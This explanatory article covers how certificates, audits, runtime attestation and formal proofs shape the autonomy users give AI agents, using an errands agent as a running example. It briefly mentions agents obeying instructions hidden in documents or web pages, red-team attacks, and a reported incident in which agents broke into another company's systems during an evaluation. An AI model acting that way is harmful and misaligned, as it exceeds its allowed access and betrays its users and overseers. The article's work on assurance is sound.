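# How certification and verification claims affect the autonomy people give AI agents

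## Autonomy, trust and assurance claims

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal set by its user, for example by sending messages, buying things, editing files or running code. Users have to decide how much an agent may do without asking them first. Vendors, auditors and researchers try to influence that decision with assurance claims, which are statements that someone has checked the system. Many of these claims are certificates, in which an issuer states that a system or its maker met a written standard at a given time. A few rest on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Users usually see only a seal, a small mark on a download page or settings screen.

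Suppose a user has just installed an agent to handle household errands. The set-up screen shows a "certified" mark and two switches, one that lets the agent send emails from the user's account without review and another that lets it pay with the user's card, up to a monthly limit. With both switches off, the agent prepares everything but the user has to approve each step, which is slow. Turning both on lets the agent finish the errands while the user is at work, but it could misread an instruction and send the landlord a mistaken email or waste a few hundred pounds. The user has never seen this agent work and has not been told what the issuer of the mark checked.

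### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of how such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. For agents, it adopts the newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement and names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role.

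*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses a research report on the economics of generative AI as its worked example. The table below applies the same levels to booking a family weekend at a guesthouse, with the controls that the Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of the paper gives for each level.

| Level | User's role | Booking the guesthouse | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
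| 1 | Operator | The user searches and compares. On request, the agent summarises reviews or drafts an email to the owner. | The user runs the whole task; the agent carries out nothing without a request or an approval. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent checks availability while the user settles dates with the family. | The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any time. |
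| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks whether a garden matters more than the price. | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a guesthouse and writes to the owner. It comes back only for card details or a yes to the deposit. | The user signs off on consequential actions, some of them listed in advance, and helps when the agent gets stuck. |
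| 5 | Observer | The agent picks, writes and pays. The user finds the booking in the activity log. | The user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Both switches on the set-up screen are near the top of this scale. An agent that writes emails freely but has payments on its approval list, so that the user must approve each one, is at level 4. If the user takes payments off that list, that part of the job in effect moves to level 5 while the rest stays where it was. A single level for the whole agent is therefore too coarse to describe the choice the user faces.

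Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very good agent can ask before every step, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-scoped job. They also keep autonomy apart from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision combines low agency with high autonomy. On the errands screen, giving the agent a card number raises its agency, and letting it pay without asking raises its autonomy. A high test score for booking rooms measures capability, and the user still has to decide how often the agent should ask. (Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would cap an agent's level.)

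Approval at level 4 may protect less than it appears to. The three researchers list rubber-stamping among the open problems in the Knight First Amendment Institute edition. They say a disengaged user approves with less care, and the agent may misjudge which actions are important enough to need approval. Their example is a level 4 agent that can earn money on its own account once a user clicks "approve". If the user approves with little thought, the risk is close to that of a level 5 agent that never asks.

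The scale is a set of reasoned sketches, not derived from observing users, and its role names can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, sets it beside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that uses the same words for the AI's role instead of the user's. A seal reading "consultant level" could therefore mean that the AI acts only when a person invokes it, as on the earlier scale, or that the agent leads the work and the user is the consultant.

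### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually does what the user needs. Trust is the user's attitude toward the agent. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. "Agent" here means any person or automation that acts on someone's behalf. The research reviewed in the paper comes from cockpits, ships, cars and process plants, and long predates today's AI agents. Reliance is what the user does, such as turning on the agent's ability to make payments or never checking the messages it has sent.

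Lee and See separate trust, which is an attitude, from behaviour because other factors affect whether one leads to the other. In the psychological framework they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The distinction matters for research on seals because a questionnaire in which people say they trust a certified agent more does not measure whether they would let it spend their money. Researchers also define trust differently. Another widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes it a *willingness* to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to a decision than an attitude is.

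Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the system's trustworthiness for the task at hand. Poor calibration can lead to two kinds of behaviour, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse and disuse. Misuse, or overreliance, is relying on automation where it is wrong or has not been shown to be safe, and it leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is underusing automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Lee and See describe a case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As a case of disuse, they describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. The errands user risks misuse by turning on payments because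 of a mark, and disuse by hand-approving every routine reminder from an agent that gets reminders right.

Lee and See also use "functional specificity" for how closely trust follows the abilities of particular functions rather than the system as a whole, and "temporal specificity" for how closely it follows changes over time. A single seal for an entire agent gives the user little help with either. If the issuer tested only the email function, and did so last spring, the seal may well lead the user to trust the agent with payments today.

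### How a user arrives at a judgement

Users cannot observe a system's trustworthiness directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how people judge it anyway. The core of the model comes from psychological research on how people judge one another's personalities. Extraversion, for example, can't be observed directly either, but an observer may infer it, perhaps wrongly, from bright clothes and a lot of talking. Users likewise judge a system from the cues they notice, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, an error message, a polished interface, a company logo or a label. The model's term for this judgement is perceived trustworthiness.

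People deciding how far to trust a system are estimating its actual trustworthiness, which Schlicker and colleagues define as how well the system's characteristics fit one person's standards for a given task at a given time. A novice at a diagnostic task might find 85 per cent accuracy good enough, while an expert who does better unaided would want 95 per cent. The researchers also describe two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both require a skin-cancer classifier to be right 90 per cent of the time. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin meets that standard only for the first person. An issuer that grants one certification mark for everyone has to choose whose standard to apply.

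The accuracy of the user's estimate depends on four conditions, and a failure in any one can make the estimate wrong. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it actually correlates with trustworthiness, and it must be available to the user. The user must then detect it and utilise it properly, giving it the right meaning and weight.

A seal enters this process as a secondary cue, one that comes from another party's assessment instead of from the system itself. Designers test their system and publish figures, an issuer uses those figures and perhaps runs tests of its own, a manager buys the product partly because of the certificate, and the end user sees the mark. Each party judges by its own standards and passes on only a summary. For someone without the time or skill to test software this is a real saving. It also gives errors several places to get in, which the errands agent can illustrate:

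- **Relevance.** The issuer checked how the vendor stores data, and the user is worried about wrong payments. Or the vendor has changed the agent since the check; Schlicker and colleagues suggest expiry dates for cues that go stale. A vendor may also cheat, as Volkswagen did with its emissions data.
- **Availability.** The audit report is confidential. The issuer may itself have received one accuracy figure from the designer, with no breakdown of the kinds of error.
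- **Detection.** The limits of the certificate sit behind a faint link that the user never notices.
- **Utilisation.** The user sees the mark, takes it to cover everything that matters to them, and stops looking.

The last of these can happen even when the issuer is honest and careful. Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who see a "trustworthy AI" label may assume the system meets their own standards, and they want issuers to print a summary of the standards used beside the label. Their evidence comes from research on older labels, which found similar misreadings of ecolabels, fair-trade labels and online-shop seals. They also distinguish accurate judgements from justified ones. A user who interprets every available cue sensibly can still be wrong about an agent if the cue that mattered was missing, and in that case it is up to whoever controls the information to fix the problem.

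In the model, perceived trustworthiness must pass one threshold before a user is willing to trust an agent, and a second before the user acts on that trust. The second threshold depends on the stakes. A user who sees a seal may therefore let an agent use email but not make payments, and a seal could raise trust slightly without changing any permissions.

Schlicker and colleagues present a theoretical model without new data. They concede that its parts are hard to measure and that people often do not know which cues they used. The model does not predict how much a seal will influence anyone, but it is useful for finding what went wrong when a seal misleads people. For example, if the issuer tested the wrong thing, rewording the seal will not help.

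### Why a seal might work

One account comes from signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973 for job markets. The theory deals with situations where two parties have access to different information (see the review by Connelly, Certo and colleagues, *Signaling Theory*, 2011). The vendor of an AI agent knows far more about it than the user does. Any vendor can write "safe and reliable" on a website at no cost, so users learn little from those words. They can learn more from a certification seal if vendors of poor agents find it too expensive to get.

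The condition is easy to write down. Let *b* be the extra income a seal brings, *c*<sub>good</sub> what it costs the maker of a trustworthy agent to obtain one, and *c*<sub>poor</sub> what it costs the maker of a poor one. The seal separates the two when

*c*<sub>good</sub> < *b* < *c*<sub>poor</sub>.

Suppose a seal is worth £100,000 in sales. A good vendor can pass the audit for £40,000, while a poor one would have to spend £150,000 on repairs first. Only the good vendor applies, so users can rely on the seal to identify it. Now suppose the issuer relaxes the test until the poor vendor can pass for £60,000. Both apply, and users can no longer tell them apart by the seal. Raising the fee does not solve this by itself, because both vendors would still buy the seal if it cost each of them £90,000. The seal separates them only if passing costs the poor vendor sufficiently more than the good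 one, which depends on how hard the test is to pass with a bad product.

The evidence on whether real certificates meet this condition predates AI agents and concerns firms. *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry* examined certification under the capability maturity model, a standard for software processes, between 1997 and 2002, and found that more cost-effective firms were more likely to seek and obtain it. Signalling would predict this result, but so, roughly, would another explanation the study considered, that well-run firms expected the process to make them more efficient. *Contrasting Institutional and Game theoretic models to explain the Adoption Process*, on the ISO 9000 quality standard, describes how institutional pressures can lead weak performers to adopt the standard along with strong ones, so that buyers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Vendors of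 agents could come under the same pressure once corporate customers start to demand a certificate from everyone.

Psychology offers a different account, in which a seal can persuade people even if it was easy to earn. In the 1980s Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to persuasion. People who are motivated and able to think through the arguments ("elaboration") take the central route and weigh the evidence. Everyone else takes the peripheral route and relies on simple cues, such as whether the source looks like an authority. Attitudes formed by the central route tend to last longer and predict behaviour better. Someone setting up an errands agent late in the evening is unlikely to study an audit report and may rely on the seal instead.

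Lee and See describe something similar for automation. Besides analysing evidence, people judge by category, which takes less mental effort. They presume that a thing is trustworthy because of the standards or procedures that apply to it. Two of the findings Lee and See review suggest that second-hand information can affect trust before people have experience with a system, or even against that experience. Operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose started out with high faith in it. People who had become slow to respond to a warning system after false alarms responded faster again when gossip understated its false-alarm rate. Lee and See add that trust by category can be fragile, since it may collapse when something abnormal happens. These findings come from plant controls and alarms, so they show that such shortcuts exist but not how strong they are with agents.

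Both accounts can be true of the same seal. A busy user may rely on it as a shortcut, which will serve them well as long as the signalling condition holds for the property they care about, even if they have never thought about that condition. The accounts differ on what happens when seals become easy to get. If users treat a seal as a signal, those who learn that an issuer passes nearly every applicant should discount its seal and keep the agent's payment permission off. If they treat it as a shortcut, a lax issuer's seal should affect the permissions they grant about as much as a strict issuer's, especially among people who never open the report. An experiment could test this by varying the issuer's strictness and recording which permissions people grant.

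## What certificates and proofs establish about an AI agent

A "certified" mark on an errands agent's set-up screen could be based on an audit of the vendor's procedures, a series of test attacks on the agent, a check of who operates it, a signed record of the software that ran, or a mathematical proof. A user who knows that an agent passed one of these checks still knows little about whether it would pass the others. Most descriptions of the certification schemes come from firms that run them or earn fees from them. The research on proofs is more independent, but much of it concerns older software or AI systems simpler than today's agents.

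### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It requires a "management system", meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews the organisation uses to run that work. An auditor looks for evidence that these exist and that staff follow them.

AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that auditors assess only the management system, so a person cannot hold the certificate as proof of competence in AI management. A sole trader can obtain one, but only as a one-person organisation that operates such a system.

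The auditor certifies the vendor's process for managing risk, not the agent itself. Suppose the vendor of the errands agent finds in its own tests that the agent misreads one instruction in fifty. The vendor records this in its risk register, assigns someone to monitor it and ships the product with a warning. An auditor could well find that process in order, even though the agent would still occasionally send the user's landlord a mistaken email.

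ISO/IEC 42001 certification has a developed system of oversight. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets rules for the certification bodies. According to the summary by iTeh Standards, it covers how they set the scope and length of an audit, carry out surveillance, re-certify clients, and suspend or withdraw certificates. National accreditation bodies then decide which firms may certify. In the United States that body is ANAB, and the first firm it accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 was the auditor Schellman. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Schellman staff members Manimbo and Sigman (2026) describe a surge of interest in the certificate over the previous year.

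Certificates for ISO management systems normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A vendor can replace the language model inside its agent several times in that period and keep the certificate, provided it follows its own procedures each time. The certificate is useful to a company choosing a supplier, since an organisation that tracks its incidents is more likely to fix them, but a user deciding whether to let the agent make payments needs evidence about the agent itself.

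### AIUC-1 and the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 to supply that evidence. Its founders sell the certificate as a way to get cautious companies to adopt agents. Nat Friedman, who led AIUC's first funding round, ran GitHub when it launched the coding assistant Copilot. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that all of Copilot's customers had been wary of adopting it.

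AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, which Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes in some detail. (Mindgard sells testing tools for companies that want the certificate.)

- Data and privacy controls limit what the agent can reach and what it can leak, for instance when an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads.
- Security controls deal with attacks on the agent and on the servers that link it to other systems.
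- Safety controls restrict harmful outputs and actions, and send high-stakes operations to a human.
- Reliability covers invented facts, inconsistent answers and failures under load.
- Accountability covers the agent's identity and permissions, its logs and the points at which a person must approve.
- Society covers wider harms such as biased decisions.

The individual controls in AIUC-1 are fairly concrete. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that include encrypting the environment where the model runs, writing a taxonomy of risks for the particular application, and testing internally before any system change that needs formal approval. It describes the safety controls as protecting customers and the vendor's brand, and angry replies are among the outputs to prevent. The consortium behind the standard consists of security leaders at large companies, whose concerns only partly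 overlap with those of a person who wants an agent to pay the right plumber.

The vendor and auditor first define the product or agent under assessment and review its architecture, according to the client page of Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers these audits. AIUC then helps the vendor close gaps in its policies and software. Next, according to Schellman, AIUC attacks the system with scenarios based on real incidents, looking for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe tool calls. Finally, the auditor carries out a full audit of production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. Some of this still concerns the organisation. The British standards body BSI also carries out audits for the scheme, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

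The tests are the main advance over ISO/IEC 42001, and their number varies widely. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for its platform aIQ Capture. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs, whose customers run voice agents. Mindgard cautions that the larger figure reflects coverage across categories of attack and includes many variants of the same technique, and that a large library helps only if it fits the agent's tools and permissions. A voice agent, for example, has quite different weaknesses from an agent that runs code.

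In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC claims that testing "proved the robustness" of the product. Kvist was more careful in an interview on *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, cited *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper in which human attackers got past essentially every defence they tried, and asked how AIUC knows when to stop testing. Kvist replied that there is no single neat answer. He said that any system can be breached with enough effort, and that the market determines how much assurance customers will pay for. A pass is therefore useful evidence that the agent held up well enough against the attacks AIUC tried, but it is much weaker than proof of robustness.

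Sources disagree somewhat about how much of the standard depends on tests. Mindgard writes that a vendor cannot satisfy the security, safety and reliability areas with documents alone. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser warns that documentation can be enough for some of the judgement-based controls under safety and society, and advises buyers to ask what testing supports those controls.

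### Which agent, and for how long

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so, as Zeltser points out, the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools, data flows and deployment are covered. He recommends that buyers find out these details and the model versions, because a report on "the agent" with no further detail probably won't match what they use.

Announcements tend to blur what was certified. In its headline, KPMG calls itself the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability, and in the text it says it has "achieved" certification, but AIUC tested one named platform. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, added AIUC-1 to its public registry in June 2026 and presents the listing as a way to identify *providers* that have demonstrated safe agents. A reader could easily conclude that everything from those providers has passed.

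A certificate for a platform also doesn't cover how each customer sets it up. ElevenLabs's platform runs over three million agents for other businesses, and a bank's agent has different instructions and access from a restaurant's. AIUC's Kvist said on the podcast that the firm was experimenting with certificates for individual deployments, such as a bank's support agent with that bank's own policies and customers. He described testing in the customer's own environment as the most assurance an enterprise can get. If someone connects a certified errands agent to a new email account and payment service, AIUC may never have tested that combination.

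The certificate lasts twelve months, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, adding new attacks as they become known. These tests are far more frequent than ISO audits, but an agent can change in a week. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, or grace period for repairs.

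### Who checks the checker

For ISO/IEC 42001, separate bodies write the standard, accredit the certifiers and carry out the audits. For AIUC-1, AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. The vendor picks its auditor and pays for the assessment. Kvist said Labenz's suggested price of five or six figures a year was broadly correct.

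More firms have joined since. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer and full accreditation in November, after AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, a company that makes customer-service agents (Sensiba, 2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, partnered with AIUC on a certification that the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI agents. Outside auditors who examine code and logs make it harder for a vendor to invent evidence, but they still work to AIUC's standard, with AIUC's accreditation, and alongside AIUC's own test results.

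According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A certifier loses revenue if it turns away too many paying customers, and if it helps a vendor repair an agent before testing it, it is partly assessing its own work.

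Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani answer that rating agencies lost nothing directly when their ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC has "skin in the game" through insurance, because certifying bad agents will lead to claims. Kvist's model is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers set up when electrical wiring was causing house fires, and whose mark is still on light bulbs.

The reply is partly persuasive, but AIUC doesn't carry the losses in the way that phrase suggests. The insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories paid for the fires themselves, whereas Dattani explained on the podcast that AIUC planned to act as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies for insurers who hold the risk. AIUC's pay would fall, perhaps to nothing, if claims ran high, and Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with it. Mindgard later wrote that a licensed insurer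 is liable for claims and that AIUC earns commission that may depend on results. Labenz, who interviewed them on the podcast, had invested in AIUC.

Even if the arrangement works as planned, insurance gives AIUC only a partial incentive to certify carefully. A vendor that buys the certificate without the insurance pays AIUC a fee and can never cost it a claim. Harm that no policy covers, such as an embarrassing email to a landlord, doesn't reduce AIUC's commission either. The strength of the incentive depends on how AIUC's income divides between certification and insurance, and on how many certified agents it insures. The founders gave no figures for either.

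### Verified identity

An agent may carry a credential that proves who operates it, much as a website's certificate ties the site to a domain name. The certificate company Entrust has launched a programme to develop such credentials with its business customers. In its proposal, the person and the agent each have a verifiable identity, so anyone can trace an action to a confirmed human and a particular agent. Entrust also proposes that a system check the agent's permissions each time it acts.

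Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, has set up a focus group that separates an AI agent's identity from its trustworthiness. Identity covers which agent started a transaction, which organisation deployed it and whom it represents. The group treats whether the agent will stay within approved boundaries as a separate question, for which it plans security criteria and continuous assessment. It scheduled its first meeting for November 2026.

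An identity credential helps the people an agent deals with. A guesthouse owner can use it to confirm that a booking request comes from a family's agent and to know whom to contact if the deposit bounces. The family learns much less from the credential, because an agent that follows instructions hidden in a malicious web page still makes every payment under a valid identity.

### TRACE and the record of a run

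A certificate records a past check, and the user has to assume that the same software is still running. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over governance of TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification meant to replace that assumption with evidence. OPAQUE, which sells technology for running software in protected hardware, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

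TRACE relies on attestation, a method with three roles. The attester is the machine that runs the agent. Its processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key the software can't alter. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The relying party, perhaps a bank, then decides whether to accept the agent's request. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a TRACE record links the runtime environment, the software executed, the policies applied, the classes of data involved and the tools used. TRACE also uses hardware encryption that keeps the cloud provider's administrators from reading the agent's memory.

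OPAQUE illustrated the need with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force while the agents ran. The argument also applies to certificates. If both sides kept the fingerprints, a record of this kind could show a buyer that the model version AIUC tested in spring is the one that handled a request in autumn.

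A TRACE record shows what ran, but someone else has to judge whether the result was good. If the spending policy allows £200 and the agent pays £180 to the wrong plumber, the record will still be complete and every signature will be valid. TRACE is also new. Developers downloaded its reference library nearly 135,000 times within ten weeks, but a download doesn't mean anybody is checking the records.

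### How formal verification works

Testers try a finite number of inputs. In formal verification, a computer program called a solver reasons about every possible input at once, which it can do only for a property that somebody has written as a formula. The work has four steps:

1. Engineers describe the system mathematically, as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*). This description is the system model.
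2. They write down the property they want, the specification, in the same language.
3. The solver searches for an input that fits the model and violates the specification.
4. If the solver establishes that there is no such input, the property is proved. If there is one, it returns it as a counterexample, which the engineers can use to repair the system. On large problems the solver may also run out of time with no answer.

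Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, give an example in which the user hands over real decisions. A robo-advisor is a program that invests a client's money on the basis of a questionnaire. They write the desired property, for an advisor that they later described to participants in an experiment, roughly as follows, with brackets added here for clarity:

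∀*x*: (RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(*x*) → PossiblyHighRisk(*f*(*x*)))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". So for every set of answers *x*, if the answers mark the client as risk-averse, the recommended portfolio *f*(*x*) is low-risk. If they mark the client as risk-seeking, the portfolio may be high-risk.

A simplified example shows what the solver adds to testing. A client states a risk appetite *r* from 0 to 10 and an investment period *h* of up to 40 years, and the advisor puts 4*r* + 0.5*h* per cent of the money in shares. Risk-averse clients, those with *r* of 3 or less, should get low-risk portfolios, those with no more than 20 per cent in shares. A tester who tries risk-averse clients with periods of up to 16 years finds nothing wrong, because the worst case, *r* = 3 and *h* = 16, gives exactly 12 + 8 = 20 per cent. The solver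 searches for any values with *r* ≤ 3, *h* ≤ 40 and 4*r* + 0.5*h* > 20. It might return *r* = 3 and *h* = 40, for which the advisor would put 32 per cent in shares. The engineers then add a rule that caps shares at 20 per cent whenever *r* is 3 or less, and a second run of the solver shows that no counterexample exists.

Formally verifying a system gives a stronger result than any number of passed tests. Tausch and colleagues go further, writing that a verified system can be used safely in the real world and that verification offers an absolute level of reliability. Both claims hold only for the property stated in the verified formula.

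The proof does not cover returns. The specification defines "low-risk" as a limit on shares, and a portfolio can meet that definition and still lose money. Government bonds, which cautious savers usually hold, fell sharply in 2022. Few clients will ever see the formula, so a client who hears that an advisor is "mathematically proven" may wrongly expect a profit.

The proof also covers only *x*, the value the program receives, and cannot establish that *x* describes the client. If a nervous client taps 8 instead of 3, the questionnaire measures optimism better than tolerance for loss, or a web form reverses the scale before passing the answer on, the advisor will treat that client as risk-seeking and the property will still hold.

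Even a formula and its plain-English version can differ. Tausch and colleagues describe a property under which the advisor recommends riskier portfolios only to users who say they are comfortable with risk. Their formula is weaker because it restricts what risk-averse clients may receive but sets no limit for clients who are neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking. In the toy version, the advisor could put a client with *r* = 5 entirely into shares without violating the formula. To match the description, the engineers would need to add the condition that a high-risk portfolio implies a risk-seeking client. The solver would not detect the omission, because it checks only the specification it receives.

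### Proofs around a language model

Unlike a robo-advisor, which takes a handful of numbers and returns a portfolio, an agent built on a language model takes any text at all. The model also has billions of parameters, far beyond what solvers can handle for properties of practical interest. A harder problem is that no one knows how to write a property like "this email will not offend the landlord" as a formula over words.

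Engineers therefore tend to leave the model unproved and verify a smaller program around it. The model proposes an action, such as a payment, and this program, the policy enforcer, allows or blocks it. For a monthly spending cap the specification could be:

∀*q*: Allowed(*q*) → amount(*q*) + spent ≤ cap

The proof shows that the enforcer allows a payment only if the amount plus what the agent has already spent this month stays within the cap. It assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model makes mistakes or is under an attacker's control.

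In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division announced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The service intercepts the tool calls that an agent makes through a gateway and checks each against rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Amazon's engineers built a model of Cedar in the proof assistant Lean and proved several properties of it, including that Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits and that a rule forbidding a request overrides every rule permitting it.

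Cedar's production code is separate from the version used in the proofs and is written in a different programming language, so the engineers give both versions the same random inputs and compare the answers. Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that the proofs exposed 4 bugs in the component that validates policies, and that random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar, including parts the proofs did not cover.

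For the errands user's payment switch, a verified enforcer is probably the most informative of these claims, because it limits the loss. It doesn't improve the agent's judgement, so an agent with a proven £200 cap can still spend all £200 on the wrong guesthouse. Cedar decides each request from the facts it receives, so the guarantee also depends on other software supplying the correct amount already spent. If two £150 payments arrive at the same moment and that figure is out of date, both could pass. The rules also don't apply to any payment the agent can send to the bank without going through the gateway.

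### Bugs in verified software

Software that has been proved correct can still contain bugs. Distributed systems, for example, are hard to get right because they spread work across several computers that must stay consistent when messages arrive late or machines fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three research systems whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

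Researchers found 16 bugs in formally verified systems, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system, the network and the disk. The proofs relied on assumptions about this layer, such as how messages and files would behave. The other bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers then built a toolkit to test these areas, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

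The systems were prototypes with no AI in them, so the number of bugs doesn't indicate how many a commercial agent would have, though their location probably does indicate where an agent's bugs would occur. The proofs worked where they applied, which is a point in favour of verification. But an agent has many connections to unverified software, including web pages, calendars and payment services, and each connection rests on assumptions like the ones that failed.

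### Guaranteed safe AI and the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a framework that would extend proofs well beyond spending caps. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance for powerful systems in critical settings, because nobody can try every situation in advance and a failure might be irreversible.

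Checking a proof is much easier than finding it. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro suggest letting powerful AI search for proofs that a small, simple program then checks. People would need to trust the checker but not the AI that found the proof.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and someone still has to show that the symbols match the world. This is manageable for software. But for the threats that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps design a virus, a useful model would have to predict how a new molecule affects the human body, and biology has no such model. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. Dickson doubts that AI progress will remove these obstacles soon. He also argues that providing a certificate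 with a physical device would not be enough, because someone would have to keep inspecting the device to confirm that it still matched the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework partly addresses this. A world model can be deliberately cautious, covering a wide range of possible outcomes instead of predicting one, and the verifier may return an upper limit on the probability of harm when certainty isn't possible. This reduces the need for precision, but Dickson's central difficulty remains, because someone has to justify the range and the probabilities with measurements, and neither accounts for a hazard that nobody thought of. By the time the paper appeared, Dalrymple was directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, whose proposed uses include balancing an electricity grid. Engineers already have good equations for a grid, which makes it a much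 easier case than biology.

Each side of this dispute is right about some of an agent's tasks. A payment limit or a ban on deleting files concerns digital events that a program can observe completely, so a proof needs only a small model of them. Whether a message will upset its recipient depends on a person, and no equations describe a person. The table lists the limits of each kind of claim.

| Claim | Object checked | Period covered | What it does not show |
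|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's system for managing its AI work | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance audits | How any particular agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent or platform in the agreed scope, and the vendor's controls around it | Twelve months, with technical tests each quarter | Resistance to untried attacks; behaviour with other tools or settings, or after later changes |
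| Verified identity | The link between an agent, its operator and the person it represents | While the credential is valid | Whether the agent will act competently or within its instructions |
| TRACE record | The software, policies, data classes and tools in a run | That run | Whether the policies were adequate or the actions correct |
| Proof about a robo-advisor | A model of the advisor, against one formula | While the running software matches the model | Investment returns; whether the recorded answers fit the client |
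| Proof about a policy enforcer | The rules program between the language model and its tools | While the software and its connections match the proof's assumptions | Whether permitted actions are wise; anything that bypasses the enforcer |

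## How much an assurance claim should change the autonomy granted

Even a good certificate leaves some doubt about whether an agent is safe for a particular task, so the user has to act on the probability that it is. Decision theory shows how high that probability must be before it makes sense to stop approving each step, and Bayes' rule shows how much a certificate should raise it. Users' actual behavior can be judged against both results.

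### When to drop approval

Take the payment switch on the errands agent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is safe for this task, meaning that it will make payments without a serious error. If the user turns the switch on and the agent is safe, the user gains *b*, which is mostly saved time. If the agent is unsafe, the user loses *L*. Leaving the switch off is the baseline and counts as zero. On average, then, turning it on is worth

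*pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is more than zero when

*p* > *L* / (*b* + *L*).

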